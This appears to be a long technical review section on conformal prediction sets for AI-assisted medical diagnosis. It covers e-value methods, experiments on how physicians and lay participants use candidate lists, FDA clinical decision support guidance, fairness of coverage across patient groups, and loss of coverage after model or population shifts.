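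Giving every patient a list of the same length wastes attention on easy cases. Adjusting α for each patient can shorten the list, but *Adaptive Coverage Policies in Conformal Prediction* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) compares doing this after seeing the list to p-hacking, in which a researcher keeps changing an analysis until the result looks significant. In the paper's hypothetical example, a physician gets seven possible diagnoses at α = 1%, raises α to 2%, and uses the resulting list of three.

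Suppose the lists with a 1% error rate miss 10 of 1,000 patients, and the lists with a 2% error rate miss those 10 and another 10. The physician switches to the shorter 2% list for 100 patients. Based on the stated rates, she would expect 11 misses, 9 among the 900 patients with longer lists and 2 among the other 100. But the 100 patients may include all 10 whose right diagnosis is only on the longer list, in which case she misses 20. The total can't exceed 20 as long as she never goes above 2%. If she keeps raising α until the list is short enough, there is no such limit on the number of misses.

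Choosing among sets from different models carries a similar risk. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues, 2025) notes that picking the smallest of several valid sets can invalidate their coverage guarantees, and proposes a selection method that preserves coverage.

### Choosing the rate afterwards with e-values

An e-value is a number that is never negative and that averages at most 1 when a stated assumption is true. Here the assumption is exchangeability. For each candidate, the developer computes

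e-value = candidate's score / average of the n calibration scores and the candidate's score.

The right answer's score is exchangeable with the calibration scores, so its e-value averages 1. It can reach 20 in at most one case in 20, because more such cases would push the average above 1. In general, it reaches 1/α with probability at most α. A set that keeps every candidate with an e-value below 1/α therefore has coverage of at least 1 − α.

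This still works if the user chooses α after seeing the sets. Suppose each case gets a score of 0 if the set contains the right answer and 1/α if it doesn't, where α is the rate the user chose for that case. A miss then counts as 20 at a stated rate of 5%, but only 5 at 20%. A miss occurs only when the right answer's e-value is at least 1/α, so the score is never larger than that e-value. Since the e-value averages at most 1, the score does too, however the user chose α.

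*Backward Conformal Prediction* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) uses this guarantee to put the size of the list first:

1. Choose a rule for the maximum length of each list. It can be a constant or can allow longer lists for unusual patients.
2. For a new case, compute an e-value for every candidate.
3. Find the smallest α at which the list is no longer than the rule allows, and report the list with that rate.
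4. Estimate the average stated rate by treating each calibration case in turn as the new one. If the average is too high, reject the lists or allow longer ones.

Take the three emergency patients with a limit of two diagnoses. The score is minus the natural logarithm of the model's probability, and suppose that the 99 calibration scores average 0.4. For the breathless patient, heart failure has a score of 1.43 and an e-value of 3.48. Removing it requires α to be at least 1/3.48, or 29%. Asthma has a higher e-value, so it has already left the list by then. The same steps for the other patients give:

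| Patient | List | Stated error rate | Chance of a miss from the model's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever and a wet cough | pneumonia, heart failure | 17% | 13% |
| Wheezing, with a history of asthma | asthma, pneumonia | 11% | 3% |
| Suddenly short of breath | pneumonia, pulmonary embolism | 29% | 42% |

The stated rate is higher for harder cases, but it isn't the probability of a miss for an individual patient. If the model's probabilities were exactly right, 29% would be too low for the breathless patient and 11% would be too high for the wheezing one.

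*Backward Conformal Prediction* shows that the overall miss rate is at most the average stated rate, but this result relies on an approximation that works when stated rates vary little. Suppose half of the patients have a stated rate of 5% and a true miss rate of 2.5%, and the other half have a stated rate of 20% and a true miss rate of 30%. The e-value guarantee still holds, since the ratios of true to stated rates are 0.5 and 1.5, which average 1. But the sets omit the right diagnosis for 16.25% of patients, while the average stated rate is 12.5%. An appendix gives a bound that doesn't use the approximation, but that bound is higher.

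### Tests of the reverse procedure

The approximation held in the paper's experiments. The main one used photographs of ten kinds of objects and animals, and a classifier that was right 91.1% of the time. The researchers limited the sets to one, two or three labels, calibrated on 100, 1,000 or 5,000 images, and repeated each combination 200 times. Coverage was consistently higher than the average stated error rate implied. Estimates of that average from the calibration images were close to the true figure and improved with more images. Coverage also held up when the limit varied from one to three labels depending on how mixed the labels of similar images were.

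*E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* had earlier tested limits of three and five answers per set on images of handwritten characters, each with 62 possible answers. The approximation held there too. For one image, a limit of five gave a stated error rate of 7%.

In the medical example, a classifier with 97.7% accuracy sorted tumours from a breast cancer dataset as benign or malignant. At α = 2%, standard conformal prediction returned one label in 166 of 200 trials, both labels in 33 and an empty set in one. *Backward Conformal Prediction* treats the 34 sets that didn't contain exactly one label as useless to the patient, and limits every set to one label. But a set with both labels would be a good reason to order another test, and a single label with a high stated error rate is easy to mistake for a diagnosis. Limiting set size makes more sense when there are many candidates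 and a reader has time for only a few.

None of these tests used a language model. The main drawback of e-values is that they usually produce longer sets at a given error rate. The difference can be large, although Gauthier and colleagues call it slight. In the emergency example at α = 10%, e-values would keep all four diagnoses for the patient with the cough, compared with two under the standard method. They would also keep all four for the breathless patient, compared with three, and three for the wheezing patient, compared with one.

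The results also depend heavily on the choice of score, because e-values use the scores' sizes. Standard conformal prediction uses only their order, so it gives the same sets whether the score is one minus the probability or minus its logarithm. If the score were one minus the probability and the calibration scores averaged 0.3, no candidate could have an e-value above about 3.3, so the e-value method couldn't exclude any candidate at an error rate below about 31%. In *Fuzzy Prediction Sets*, Koning and van Meer (2025) note that there is little guidance on choosing the score, and propose deriving the e-value from how much the user values different strengths of evidence.

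A user can also limit the average length instead of the length of every list. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) looks for the smallest error rates that keep sets within an average of two labels and five supporting concepts. *Adaptive Coverage Policies* trains a small neural network to choose α for each case by minimizing

set size + λ × α.

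This formula has the same form as the cost table, with λ equal to the miss cost divided by the review cost. For a miss cost of 100 and a review cost of 2, λ is 50. But α here is the stated rate. If it is higher than the true miss rate, as it was on average in the photograph experiment, the network's lists will be longer than the costs justify.

Koning and van Meer would show the user the level at which each candidate drops off the list. With the e-values above, the breathless patient's levels would be 24% for asthma, 29% for heart failure, 32% for pulmonary embolism and 34% for pneumonia. A lower level means stronger evidence against a diagnosis, so a physician could require a much lower level before ruling out an embolism than before ruling out asthma. The levels aren't probabilities of disease, but a busy reader could easily mistake them for that.

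## Presenting a set to the person who decides

A prediction set can meet its coverage target and still do harm if the physician picks the wrong diagnosis from it. In the invented case from the comparison of costs, a list of three beat a single answer only if she picked correctly more than about 88% of the time. No experiment has tested how well physicians choose from lists with a coverage guarantee. The experiments with conformal sets gave members of the public simple labelling tasks, and the experiments with language models gave physicians lists without a guarantee.

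### Lists that get longer when the case is harder

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested whether people benefit from a list whose length varies with the difficulty of the case. They preregistered the study and recruited 450 people, 150 for each of three tasks: naming an everyday object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, identifying the emotion in a Reddit comment, and saying what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to. In each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's top three options, and 50 saw a conformal set.

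The researchers chose α so that the conformal sets would have about the same coverage as the lists of three:

| Task | Accuracy of model's top answer | Coverage of three options | Coverage of conformal sets | Average size of conformal sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (20 options) | 83.3% | 95.0% | 94.1% | 1.68 |
| Emotions (10 options) | 67.2% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 2.49 |
| Names (10 options) | 91.1% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.82 |

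Participants were more accurate with conformal sets than with lists of three on all three tasks, and each difference was statistically significant. On the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time with conformal sets and 55.4% with lists of three. Conformal sets clearly saved time only on the task with names.

Much of the benefit seems to come from sets with a single option, where participants did best. A follow-up on the emotion task used a version of the procedure that produced larger sets, averaging 2.77 options. Fewer sets had only one option, and accuracy fell to 56.9%.

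The trial had no group that saw only the model's top answer, so it can't show that a set is better than a single answer. On the tasks with emotions and names, the model's top answer was right more often than people using its sets were. On emotions, the model was right 67.2% of the time, and its sets contained the right answer 91.8% of the time. To match the model, participants would have had to choose correctly in 73% of the cases where the set contained the right answer, but they managed at most 64%. When a set had several options, they also couldn't follow the model's top choice, because the display hid the order and the probabilities. On the task with objects, people were more accurate than the model even without help.

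### One label, ten labels or a conformal set

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) tested both single answers and prediction sets. The 600 participants each labelled 16 photographs, choosing from 1,000 labels. They saw either no predictions, the model's top label with its probability, the top ten labels with their probabilities, or a conformal set at α = 5%. The set listed labels in order of the model's confidence, without probabilities.

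The researchers had distorted 12 of each participant's 16 photographs with effects such as blur, snow and frost. The model had not met such images in calibration, so the coverage guarantee didn't apply to them. Half of the images were easy for the model and half were hard. The table gives the estimated accuracy of the participants for some of the groups of images:

| Images | One label | Ten labels | Conformal set |
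|---|---|---|---|
| Undistorted, hard, smaller sets (average 8 labels) | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Distorted, easy | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Distorted, hard, smaller sets (average 30) | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Distorted, hard, larger sets (average 91) | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

The sets helped most when the model's first guess was usually wrong. In the third row, the top label was wrong for all ten images, and people who saw it did worse than people with no help, who were right 23.6% of the time. The conformal sets contained the right label for nine of those ten images. In the last row, though, people with no help were right 52.2% of the time, so a list of about 91 labels did not improve their accuracy.

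On the easy distorted images, all three displays always contained the right label, and participants did worst with the sets. Long sets also seemed to reduce accuracy on hard undistorted images, where accuracy with sets fell from 74.2% to 52.8% when the average set grew from 8 labels to about 52. The images may explain some of that fall, since those with larger sets were probably harder for people too. But participants also often overlooked the right label, which was in the set for 60% of the conformal group's wrong answers on undistorted images.

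Averaged over all images, accuracy was 41% without help, 63% with one label, 64% with ten and 66% with a conformal set. The conformal set's three-point advantage over one label depends on the mix of images, and a hospital with mostly easy cases might get higher accuracy with one label. The sets' high coverage on distorted images also depends partly on which images the researchers selected, and Zhang and colleagues report coverage of about 80% with other selections.

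### Physicians with lists from language models

Three studies gave physicians lists of diagnoses from a language model, and none of those lists had a coverage guarantee.

*Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) tested AMIE, a Google model tuned for medical reasoning. Twenty US internists worked on 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Two internists read each case, and each listed three to ten possible diagnoses without help. One then revised their list using search engines and the usual reference works. The other could also use AMIE, starting with a suggested request for its ten most likely diagnoses.

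The revised lists contained the right diagnosis in 51.7% of cases with AMIE and 44.4% with search, compared with 36.1% for clinicians without help. (The paper's results table gives 33.6% for all the unaided lists.) But the right diagnosis was first on the list in 25.2% of cases with AMIE and 24.3% with search, so almost all of AMIE's advantage over search was in the lower places. AMIE helped clinicians think of the right diagnosis but hardly helped them rank it first. When the right diagnosis was on their list, they put it first about 49% of the time with AMIE and 55% with search.

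Longer lists may explain part of AMIE's advantage. The average list had 6.4 diagnoses before any help, 6.9 after search and 7.6 after AMIE. AMIE alone did better than the clinicians who consulted it. It included the right diagnosis on 59.1% of its lists and put it at the top of 29.2%. McDuff and colleagues suggest that clinicians stuck too closely to their first lists, and that having to write one before seeing AMIE's may have made this worse. The cases were puzzles written to have a solution, unlike the notes a physician has when a patient arrives.

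Spitzer and colleagues, whose radiologists often went along with a wrong first item on GPT-4's list, did compare a list with a single answer. They assigned 24 radiologists to work without help, 24 to see one diagnosis, 30 to see five ranked diagnoses with a short reason for each, and 23 to see step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis. The table gives the gain in accuracy over working without help, in percentage points:

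| Format | Gain | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 5.0 | −1.8 to 11.8 |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 2.5 | −4.0 to 9.0 |
| Reasoning towards one diagnosis | 12.2 | 5.3 to 19.2 |

The list did worst of the three, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. GPT-4 produced each format separately, and the first item on its list was right in only 13 of the 20 cases, compared with 15 for the single diagnosis and 16 for the reasoning. When the researchers kept only the cases in which all the formats were equally right or wrong, accuracy was 95.8% with the list, 94.0% with the reasoning, 89.6% with the single diagnosis and 77.6% without help. With accuracy that high, the model was probably right in nearly all the cases they kept, so this check doesn't show that a list is safe when its first item is wrong. In another check, which adjusted for decision time and text length, radiologists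 with the list scored 4.8 points below those without help.

Spitzer and colleagues offer a psychological explanation. People who see several named possibilities tend to assume that the list is complete, and the effect seems to grow with the number of items. If so, a list could make a physician less likely to think of a diagnosis that isn't on it. Conformal prediction limits how often the correct diagnosis is missing from the list, but it doesn't help the physician notice when it is missing.

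### Measuring how often people follow wrong advice

A physician who agrees with a wrong suggestion might have made the same mistake without it, so the rates at which the radiologists followed wrong advice don't show whether the advice caused their errors. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a way to find out. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model. In 140 of them, chosen at random, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened and displayed a changing list of possible diagnoses. In the other 120, it ran in the background without showing the physician anything.

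The researchers compared the physician's first diagnosis with the suggestions that the assistant rated as highly likely. Their counts give these rates of agreement:

| Assistant's main suggestion | Physician agreed when it was visible | Physician agreed when it was hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |
| Wrong | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |

About 40% of the wrong suggestions matched mistakes that physicians made on their own. Showing the suggestions raised agreement by roughly the same amount whether they were right or wrong, which suggests that the physicians weren't good at telling the difference. After adjustment for physician and case, the increase for wrong suggestions was 17 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 36.8), which is consistent with the list causing no extra mistakes or many.

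Overall, the physicians benefited because the assistant was right more often than it was wrong. They had the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. As with AMIE, the evidence is weaker for the first choice. It was right in 57.0% of consultations with the assistant and 47.8% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Consultations with the assistant took 11% longer.

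The comparison favours the assistant, because physicians without it weren't allowed to look anything up. The study's affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the assistant. In an exploratory analysis, the assistant helped most in the hardest quarter of cases (a gain of 44 points) and seemed to do harm in the easiest quarter (a loss of 8). But Cusacovich and colleagues defined hard cases as those in which unaided physicians did badly, so chance alone would produce some of this pattern.

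### Automation bias and the American rules on lists

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on suggestions from an automated system. A physician may follow wrong advice or overlook a problem because the software didn't flag it. The idea that a list reduces this bias became part of American regulation in 2022.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. A law of 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts software that supports health professionals if it meets four conditions:

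1. It doesn't analyze medical images or signals such as heart traces.
2. It works with medical information about the patient, or with general sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets her review the basis for those recommendations, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA's 2022 guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, interpreted the third condition to exclude software that gives one specific diagnosis or treatment. The FDA reasoned that a user is more likely to accept a single output as correct without considering other information. Software that listed options, even in ranked order, could qualify for the exemption, but software that gave a probability or risk score for a particular disease could not, because the FDA counted that as a specific output. Adding probabilities to a list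 could therefore have turned exempt software into a regulated device.

Critics objected that this interpretation forced developers to build "artificial choice" into their tools even where clinical guidelines pointed to one best option (Danzis and Dworkin, *What FDA Guidance Means For The Future Of Health Software*, 2026). The law firm Sidley's newsletter, *Global Life Sciences Update* (2022), argued that adding unlikely options could do more harm than good when one answer is by far the most likely. It also argued that Congress can't have meant automation bias to disqualify software, since all such software involves automation. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency had relied heavily on the plural "recommendations" in the law.

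The FDA also had little evidence for the rule. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes that the agency's only citation for automation bias is a 2004 article from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. The newer experiments support the FDA's reasoning in some conditions and contradict it in others. In the image study, a single wrong label made people do worse than they would have without help, but a conformal set didn't. In the radiology study, people followed wrong advice more often when it came at the top of a list.

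The FDA revised its guidance on January 6, 2026, and replaced it with an updated version on January 29. Under *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software with one specific output still fails the third condition. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other requirements, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the rules for devices, a policy called enforcement discretion. The guidance's examples of software that can qualify include several risk scores. The guidance no longer includes the claim that automation bias is more likely with one output than with a list, and it now discusses the bias under the fourth condition.

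Developers welcomed the change, but Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that enforcement discretion is a policy the agency can withdraw. They also ask whether the agency has put innovation ahead of patient safety. They accept that the agency was at times too strict with low-risk software, but warn that risk scores and likely diagnoses could endanger patients if developers haven't properly validated them. Danzis and Dworkin add that the guidance doesn't explain how a developer should decide whether only one option is clinically appropriate.

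One of the new examples describes software whose output closely resembles a prediction set. The software lists several possible diagnoses, or just one "when alternative diagnoses are highly improbable". A conformal procedure also gives one diagnosis in clear cases and several in doubtful ones, so it doesn't have to add artificial choices to the list. But a one-answer set doesn't prove that the alternatives are highly improbable. In Mariya's test on English exam questions, 13% of Qwen's one-answer sets were wrong. A developer who wants to rely on this example should check how often one-answer sets were right in past cases, and should require a much higher rate than the overall coverage target.

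For some of the uses discussed so far, showing a list instead of a single answer doesn't change the software's legal status. A tool that reads chest X-rays fails the first condition whatever it displays. A tool for urgent decisions, such as those about the breathless patient in the emergency department, fails the fourth, because the FDA assumes the physician won't have time to review the basis for a recommendation.

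### Order, probabilities and reasons

None of the five experiments varied only the order of a list or only its probabilities, so their evidence about the best display is only suggestive.

Listing the most likely diagnosis first helps a reader who can't improve on the model's ranking. In the invented case, a reader who picked at random from an unordered list of three would be right 32% of the time, compared with 80% for the model's first answer. But an ordered list encourages readers to stop at the first item, as many of the radiologists did. It can also make a small difference look important, such as the two percentage points between pneumonia and pulmonary embolism for the breathless patient.

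Showing the probabilities would reveal how small that gap is. Probabilities may also have helped participants in the image experiment, who did better on easy distorted images when shown ten labels with their probabilities than when shown a conformal set. The probabilities don't fully explain that result, because the sets for half of those images averaged 28 labels. On the hard distorted images, the model's probabilities were misleading, and people who saw them did worse than people who saw sets. A developer should therefore show probabilities only after checking them against past cases like those the software will handle.

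Listing the main evidence for and against each diagnosis might also help, but the radiology study didn't test that format. In that study, step-by-step reasoning did better than a list with short reasons, even though it was shorter (an average of 189 words, compared with 209). Physicians who saw the steps could check them against what they knew.

The timing of the list also matters. Asking the physician for her own diagnosis before showing her the list might protect her from automation bias, but AMIE's users held on to their first ideas too firmly. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved accuracy if physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis but had little effect afterwards. A hospital that delays the list may prevent some mistakes but lose much of the benefit.

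Users' opinions are a poor guide to these choices. The radiologists found all three formats about equally helpful, although their results differed by format. Participants in the image experiment would have paid $1.70 for one label, $1.84 for ten and $1.78 for a conformal set, even though they had earned slightly more with the sets than with either of the other displays.

### Stating the guarantee

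A list with 90% coverage can be presented with the sentence "lists made this way leave out the right diagnosis for about 1 patient in 10, and the risk for this patient may be higher or lower". This is more accurate than the most natural wording, "there is a 90% chance that the right diagnosis is on this list", which is wrong for an individual patient. If the developer has enough past cases, the miss rate for lists of the same length is a better figure to give. Cresswell and colleagues warn that the overall coverage may not hold for cases with long lists.

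The participants saw the coverage figure and seemed to take account of it. They chose an answer from the conformal set 95%, 92% and 99% of the time on the three tasks, close to the stated coverage of 94%, 92% and 98%. No group saw the sets without the figure, so the figure may not have caused the match. Choosing answers outside the set at the right rate helps only if people do it when the set leaves out the correct answer.

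The display should show how many cases the developer used for calibration. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that because the usual guarantee holds for a calibration set of any size, it may encourage inexperienced clinicians to rely on calibration sets that are too small. At α = 10%, "90% coverage on average" is as true with 19 cases as with 999, but with 19 the standard deviation of long-run coverage is about 6.5 percentage points.

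A "something else" line at the end of the list could remind the physician that the right diagnosis may be missing, and could give the miss rate where she needs it. Unlike the "Everything Else" label that Noorani and colleagues calibrated, this line would appear on every list and wouldn't count towards coverage.

### Marking the dangerous candidates

The list "pneumonia, pulmonary embolism, heart failure" doesn't show a physician that missing the embolism could kill the patient within hours. The developer can add a warning next to the embolism rather than move it to the top, so that the list stays in order of likelihood. The warning could also include the test that would rule out an embolism.

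A mark can't help if the dangerous diagnosis isn't on the list, as happened with pulmonary embolism for the patient with a fever and a wet cough. The developer has to fix this before designing the display, by setting a lower error rate for embolism. But that would put embolism on many more lists, and physicians would probably stop noticing a mark they saw on almost every list. So the hospital should count how often the mark would have appeared in past cases, and how often the patient turned out to have the disease.

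The FDA advises developers to put the information that matters most for the decision first and make further detail available as needed, to avoid overloading the reader. It also recommends showing what the software doesn't know, such as missing or unexpected data. For the breathless patient, a display that follows this advice might read:

- Pneumonia
- Pulmonary embolism (**can be fatal if missed**)
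- Heart failure
- Something else (in tests on 1,000 past patients, lists like this left out the right diagnosis for about 1 in 10)
- Missing from the notes: examination of the legs

The probabilities and the evidence for each diagnosis could be one click away.

A hospital can test such a display against a single answer by giving both to physicians on past cases with known diagnoses. The test should compare the physicians' final decisions, not just whether the display included the right diagnosis, and should include many cases the model got wrong. The Spanish study had 98 consultations with a wrong suggestion, too few to tell whether the list caused extra mistakes. A similar study would need about 130 such consultations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 17-point increase. At that assistant's error rate, it would need about 700 consultations in total, and more if physicians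 differ a lot in how readily they follow advice.

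## Checking that the promised error rate holds in use

A hospital may tell its physicians that lists like this leave out the right diagnosis for about 1 patient in 10. That rate can be accurate when the hospital installs the software but wrong a year later. It can also stay accurate on average while most of the misses occur among the patients whom they harm most.

### Misses that collect in one group

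Suppose a hospital calibrates at α = 10% and then sees 1,000 patients:

| Patients | Number | Coverage | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine conditions | 900 | 95% | 45 |
| Grave conditions | 100 | 45% | 55 |
| All | 1,000 | 90% | 100 |

The hospital has met its promised error rate, but the tenth of patients with grave conditions account for more than half of the misses. If missing a routine condition has a harm score of 10 and missing a grave one has a score of 1,000, the total harm is 55,450. With 90% coverage in both groups, there would still be 100 misses, but the total harm would be 10,900.

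Small groups can have the highest miss rates. If the overall miss rate is α, a group that makes up a share π of the patients can have a miss rate of up to α/π. At α = 10%, that limit is 20% for a group containing half of the patients and 100% for a group containing a tenth.

Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, looked for such gaps in forecasts for Alzheimer's disease. In two cohorts, of 400 and 658 people, they built intervals for biological markers and cognitive scores up to four years ahead. They named the groups at highest risk before looking at coverage. With one threshold for everyone, coverage for groups at high clinical risk, such as people with severe symptoms, was on average 6.1 percentage points below the target (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 8.9). Coverage for groups defined by sex, age, education or race was on target on average, although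 it fell short for some of them too.

In the paper's headline result, high-risk groups had too little coverage in 57 of 68 combinations of group, model and error rate. The abstract attributes all 57 to the use of a single threshold. But the paper also reports that coverage was too low for 44% of the high-risk groups with a single threshold and for 71% with separate thresholds, so the 57 probably includes every combination in which either method fell short.

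### Gaps between medical specialties and patient groups

Testoni and Calixto (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measured coverage on about 870 medical exam questions from six specialties. They drew 20 answers to each question and aimed for 90% coverage:

| Model | All questions | Diagnosis questions | Lowest specialty | Highest specialty | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.5% | 85.2% | 83.3% | 89.7% | 1.08 |
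| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 93.8% | 95.3% | 91.0% | 96.5% | 1.18 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 90.1% | 89.7% | 86.2% | 92.4% | 1.40 |

Llama fell short of the target in every specialty and for every type of question. This is unlikely to be chance, since the standard error over 870 questions is only about one percentage point. Testoni and Calixto attribute the shortfall to overconfidence. The 20 samples probably agreed on most questions, including many that the model got wrong, and changing the threshold can't add an option to the prediction set if it appeared in none of the samples.

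The differences between specialties are less certain. With about 145 questions in each, the standard error is about 2.5 points, so OpenBioLLM's 86.2% in infectious diseases is compatible with true coverage of 90%. For questions that ask for a definition, the three models had coverage of 80.0%, 93.3% and 86.7%. These percentages match 12, 14 and 13 successes out of 15, so this category is probably too small to be informative.

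Some studies of fairness don't report coverage by patient group. In *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, Bhattacharyya, Pal and Chakraborti (2025) tested a Google model for skin images at an 80% target. They report how often the right label was among the top two in the set. In a collection of mostly Caucasian patients, this figure was 80% to 100% for men and women in three age groups. Coverage must be at least as high, because a label in the top two is in the set. In a collection of Asian patients, the figure was about 70% to 90%, so we can't tell whether coverage reached 80% for every condition. The second collection also has 12 conditions instead of eight, so the comparison can't show whether the model works less well for Asian patients.

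### Separate thresholds and the data they need

A separate threshold for each group fixes the shortfall if the group has enough calibration cases. Physicians don't know in advance which patients have a grave condition, so the software compares each candidate diagnosis with the threshold for that diagnosis. If the hospital in the invented case calibrates on 1,000 patients, only 100 have grave conditions, so long-run coverage for that group could easily be 3 percentage points off target by chance. Reducing that error to 1 point would take about 10,000 patients.

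Using a separate threshold for each group can make coverage worse when a group has too few cases. For groups with fewer than the 19 cases that α = 5% requires, Zhong and colleagues used the largest score as the threshold, which gives coverage of n/(n + 1) for n cases, or 90% for nine. In one cohort, coverage for patients with severe symptoms was 87.5% with a single threshold and 72.5% with separate ones, against a target of 95%.

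They fixed this by training ten versions of the model, each leaving out a different tenth of the patients. Almost every patient could then serve as a calibration case for a version that hadn't trained on them. The typical group grew from about 17 calibration visits to about 78. Coverage for patients with severe symptoms rose to 95%, but the intervals became twice as wide. That result is based on only 40 visits, and the formal guarantee for pooled cases is weaker, with coverage of roughly 1 − 2α. For patients with both severe symptoms and a genetic risk, pooling still left only about 12 calibration visits, and coverage stayed at 91%.

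Another remedy is to merge groups whose scores look alike. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) describes a test that sorted many small groups into eight clusters, each with its own threshold. Coverage within the groups became more stable from run to run, but its average no longer exactly matched the target.

### Equal coverage and equal benefit

Equal coverage doesn't guarantee that every group benefits equally from the sets. If the model is less accurate for one group, that group's sets must be larger to reach the same coverage, which makes them less helpful.

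Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Procedure*, measured how much prediction sets improved each group's odds of a correct decision. A disparity of 26% means that the improvement in the odds was 26% larger for one group than for another. They took results for people from earlier trials and ran the same tasks with language models as the decision-makers:

| Task | People, one threshold | People, separate thresholds | Language model, one threshold | Language model, separate thresholds |
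|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation from a photograph | 26% | 51% | 9% | 38% |
| Occupation from a biography | 12% | 33% | 6.9% | 8.1% |
| Emotion from a recording | 1% | 28% | 11% | 79% |

Separate thresholds for age groups or for men and women increased the disparity every time. With a fourth task added, on predicting income, the disparity tended to be larger for methods with smaller gaps in coverage and smaller for methods with smaller gaps in set size. These trends rest on five methods per task and don't prove cause and effect. The language models also matched people on which method was less fair, but not on how large the disparity was.

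Liu and colleagues advise against separate thresholds for demographic groups. They prefer to cluster answers that are similarly hard to predict and give each cluster a threshold. A separate threshold for pulmonary embolism is compatible with this advice because it depends on the diagnosis, not on who the patient is. But their measure counts every wrong answer equally, and equal set sizes could leave one group with many more missed embolisms. A hospital should therefore compare coverage, set size and final decisions across demographic groups, and prioritize coverage for potentially fatal conditions.

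### What changes after calibration

Even well-chosen thresholds no longer guarantee the promised error rate when new cases stop being exchangeable with the calibration cases. With language models, this can happen even if the patients and the model's training stay the same.

In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) changed two settings after calibration: temperature, which controls how strongly the probabilities favour the leading option, and quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. They tested eight small models under 12 combinations of these settings, with a coverage target of 90%. In the main comparison, the models ran at a temperature of 0.5 with 4-bit storage. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, coverage was 90.2% when calibration had used the same settings. When calibration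 had used one of the other 11 combinations, coverage averaged 63.9%, and the average across each model's worst combination was 50.8%. Coverage fell less on questions about everyday knowledge, from an average of 91.2% to 82.7%, and on one dataset it fell only a few points.

For example, the list for the patient with a fever and a wet cough contained pneumonia, at 62%, and heart failure, at 25%, because both were above the 20% threshold. Halving the temperature squares the model's probabilities and rescales them to add up to one, which gives 84% for pneumonia and 14% for heart failure. Heart failure now drops off the list, although nothing about the patient has changed. A threshold calibrated at the new temperature would have been lower.

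Changing the prompt or updating the model also alters the probabilities. Checking only an updated model's accuracy isn't enough, because *Continual Calibration* (2026) reports that coverage can collapse before accuracy does when developers repeatedly train a language model on new material.

Coverage can fall even further when a model is used on new kinds of patients. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) describes statistical models of kidney disease, not language models, that were applied to a different patient dataset. Coverage fell from 97% to as low as 22%, against a target of 90%. Two of the models still gave a single answer for at least 99% of the new patients, so their sets looked precise even though about three-quarters of the sets were wrong.

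Selective referral changes the software's mix of cases even when the same patients come to the hospital. In the invented case, physicians might handle 700 of the routine patients themselves and use the software for the other 200 and all 100 grave ones. If coverage within each group stays the same, the lists include the right diagnosis for 190 of those routine patients and 45 of the grave ones, or 78% of the 300.

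In finance, applicants who find out which phrases make the model rate a loan as safe may start using those phrases. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) lists questions designed to exploit the calibration set as a case where exchangeability fails, and its method does not protect against them.

### Reweighting cases and moving the threshold

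If only the mix of cases has changed, the developer can reweight the calibration set. Each calibration case gets a weight equal to the current share of cases like it divided by their share during calibration. Suppose 80 of 100 calibration patients were under 65 and 20 were older, but half of the new patients are older. Each younger calibration patient gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each older one gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The threshold is then roughly the score below which 90% of the total weight lies.

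Weighting makes these 100 cases only about as informative as 64 unweighted ones. The method also assumes that patients of the same age have the same distribution of scores as before. It can't correct for a model update, or for a kind of patient who never appeared in the calibration set.

A better score can reduce, but not remove, the damage from a shift between the calibration data and the data seen in use. *Beyond Surface Statistics* reports tests in which prediction sets were calibrated on one exam subject and used on another. A score based partly on the model's internal activity lowered the average miss rate from 14.4% to 11.9% and the average set size from 2.17 to 1.80. The paper does not claim a guarantee under such a shift.

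When the data format or processing changes, the hospital can run the old and new versions side by side on the same patients. *Conformal Calibration Transfer* (2026) describes a way to use the resulting pairs to carry the calibration over to the new version, even if nobody knows the right answers for those patients yet.

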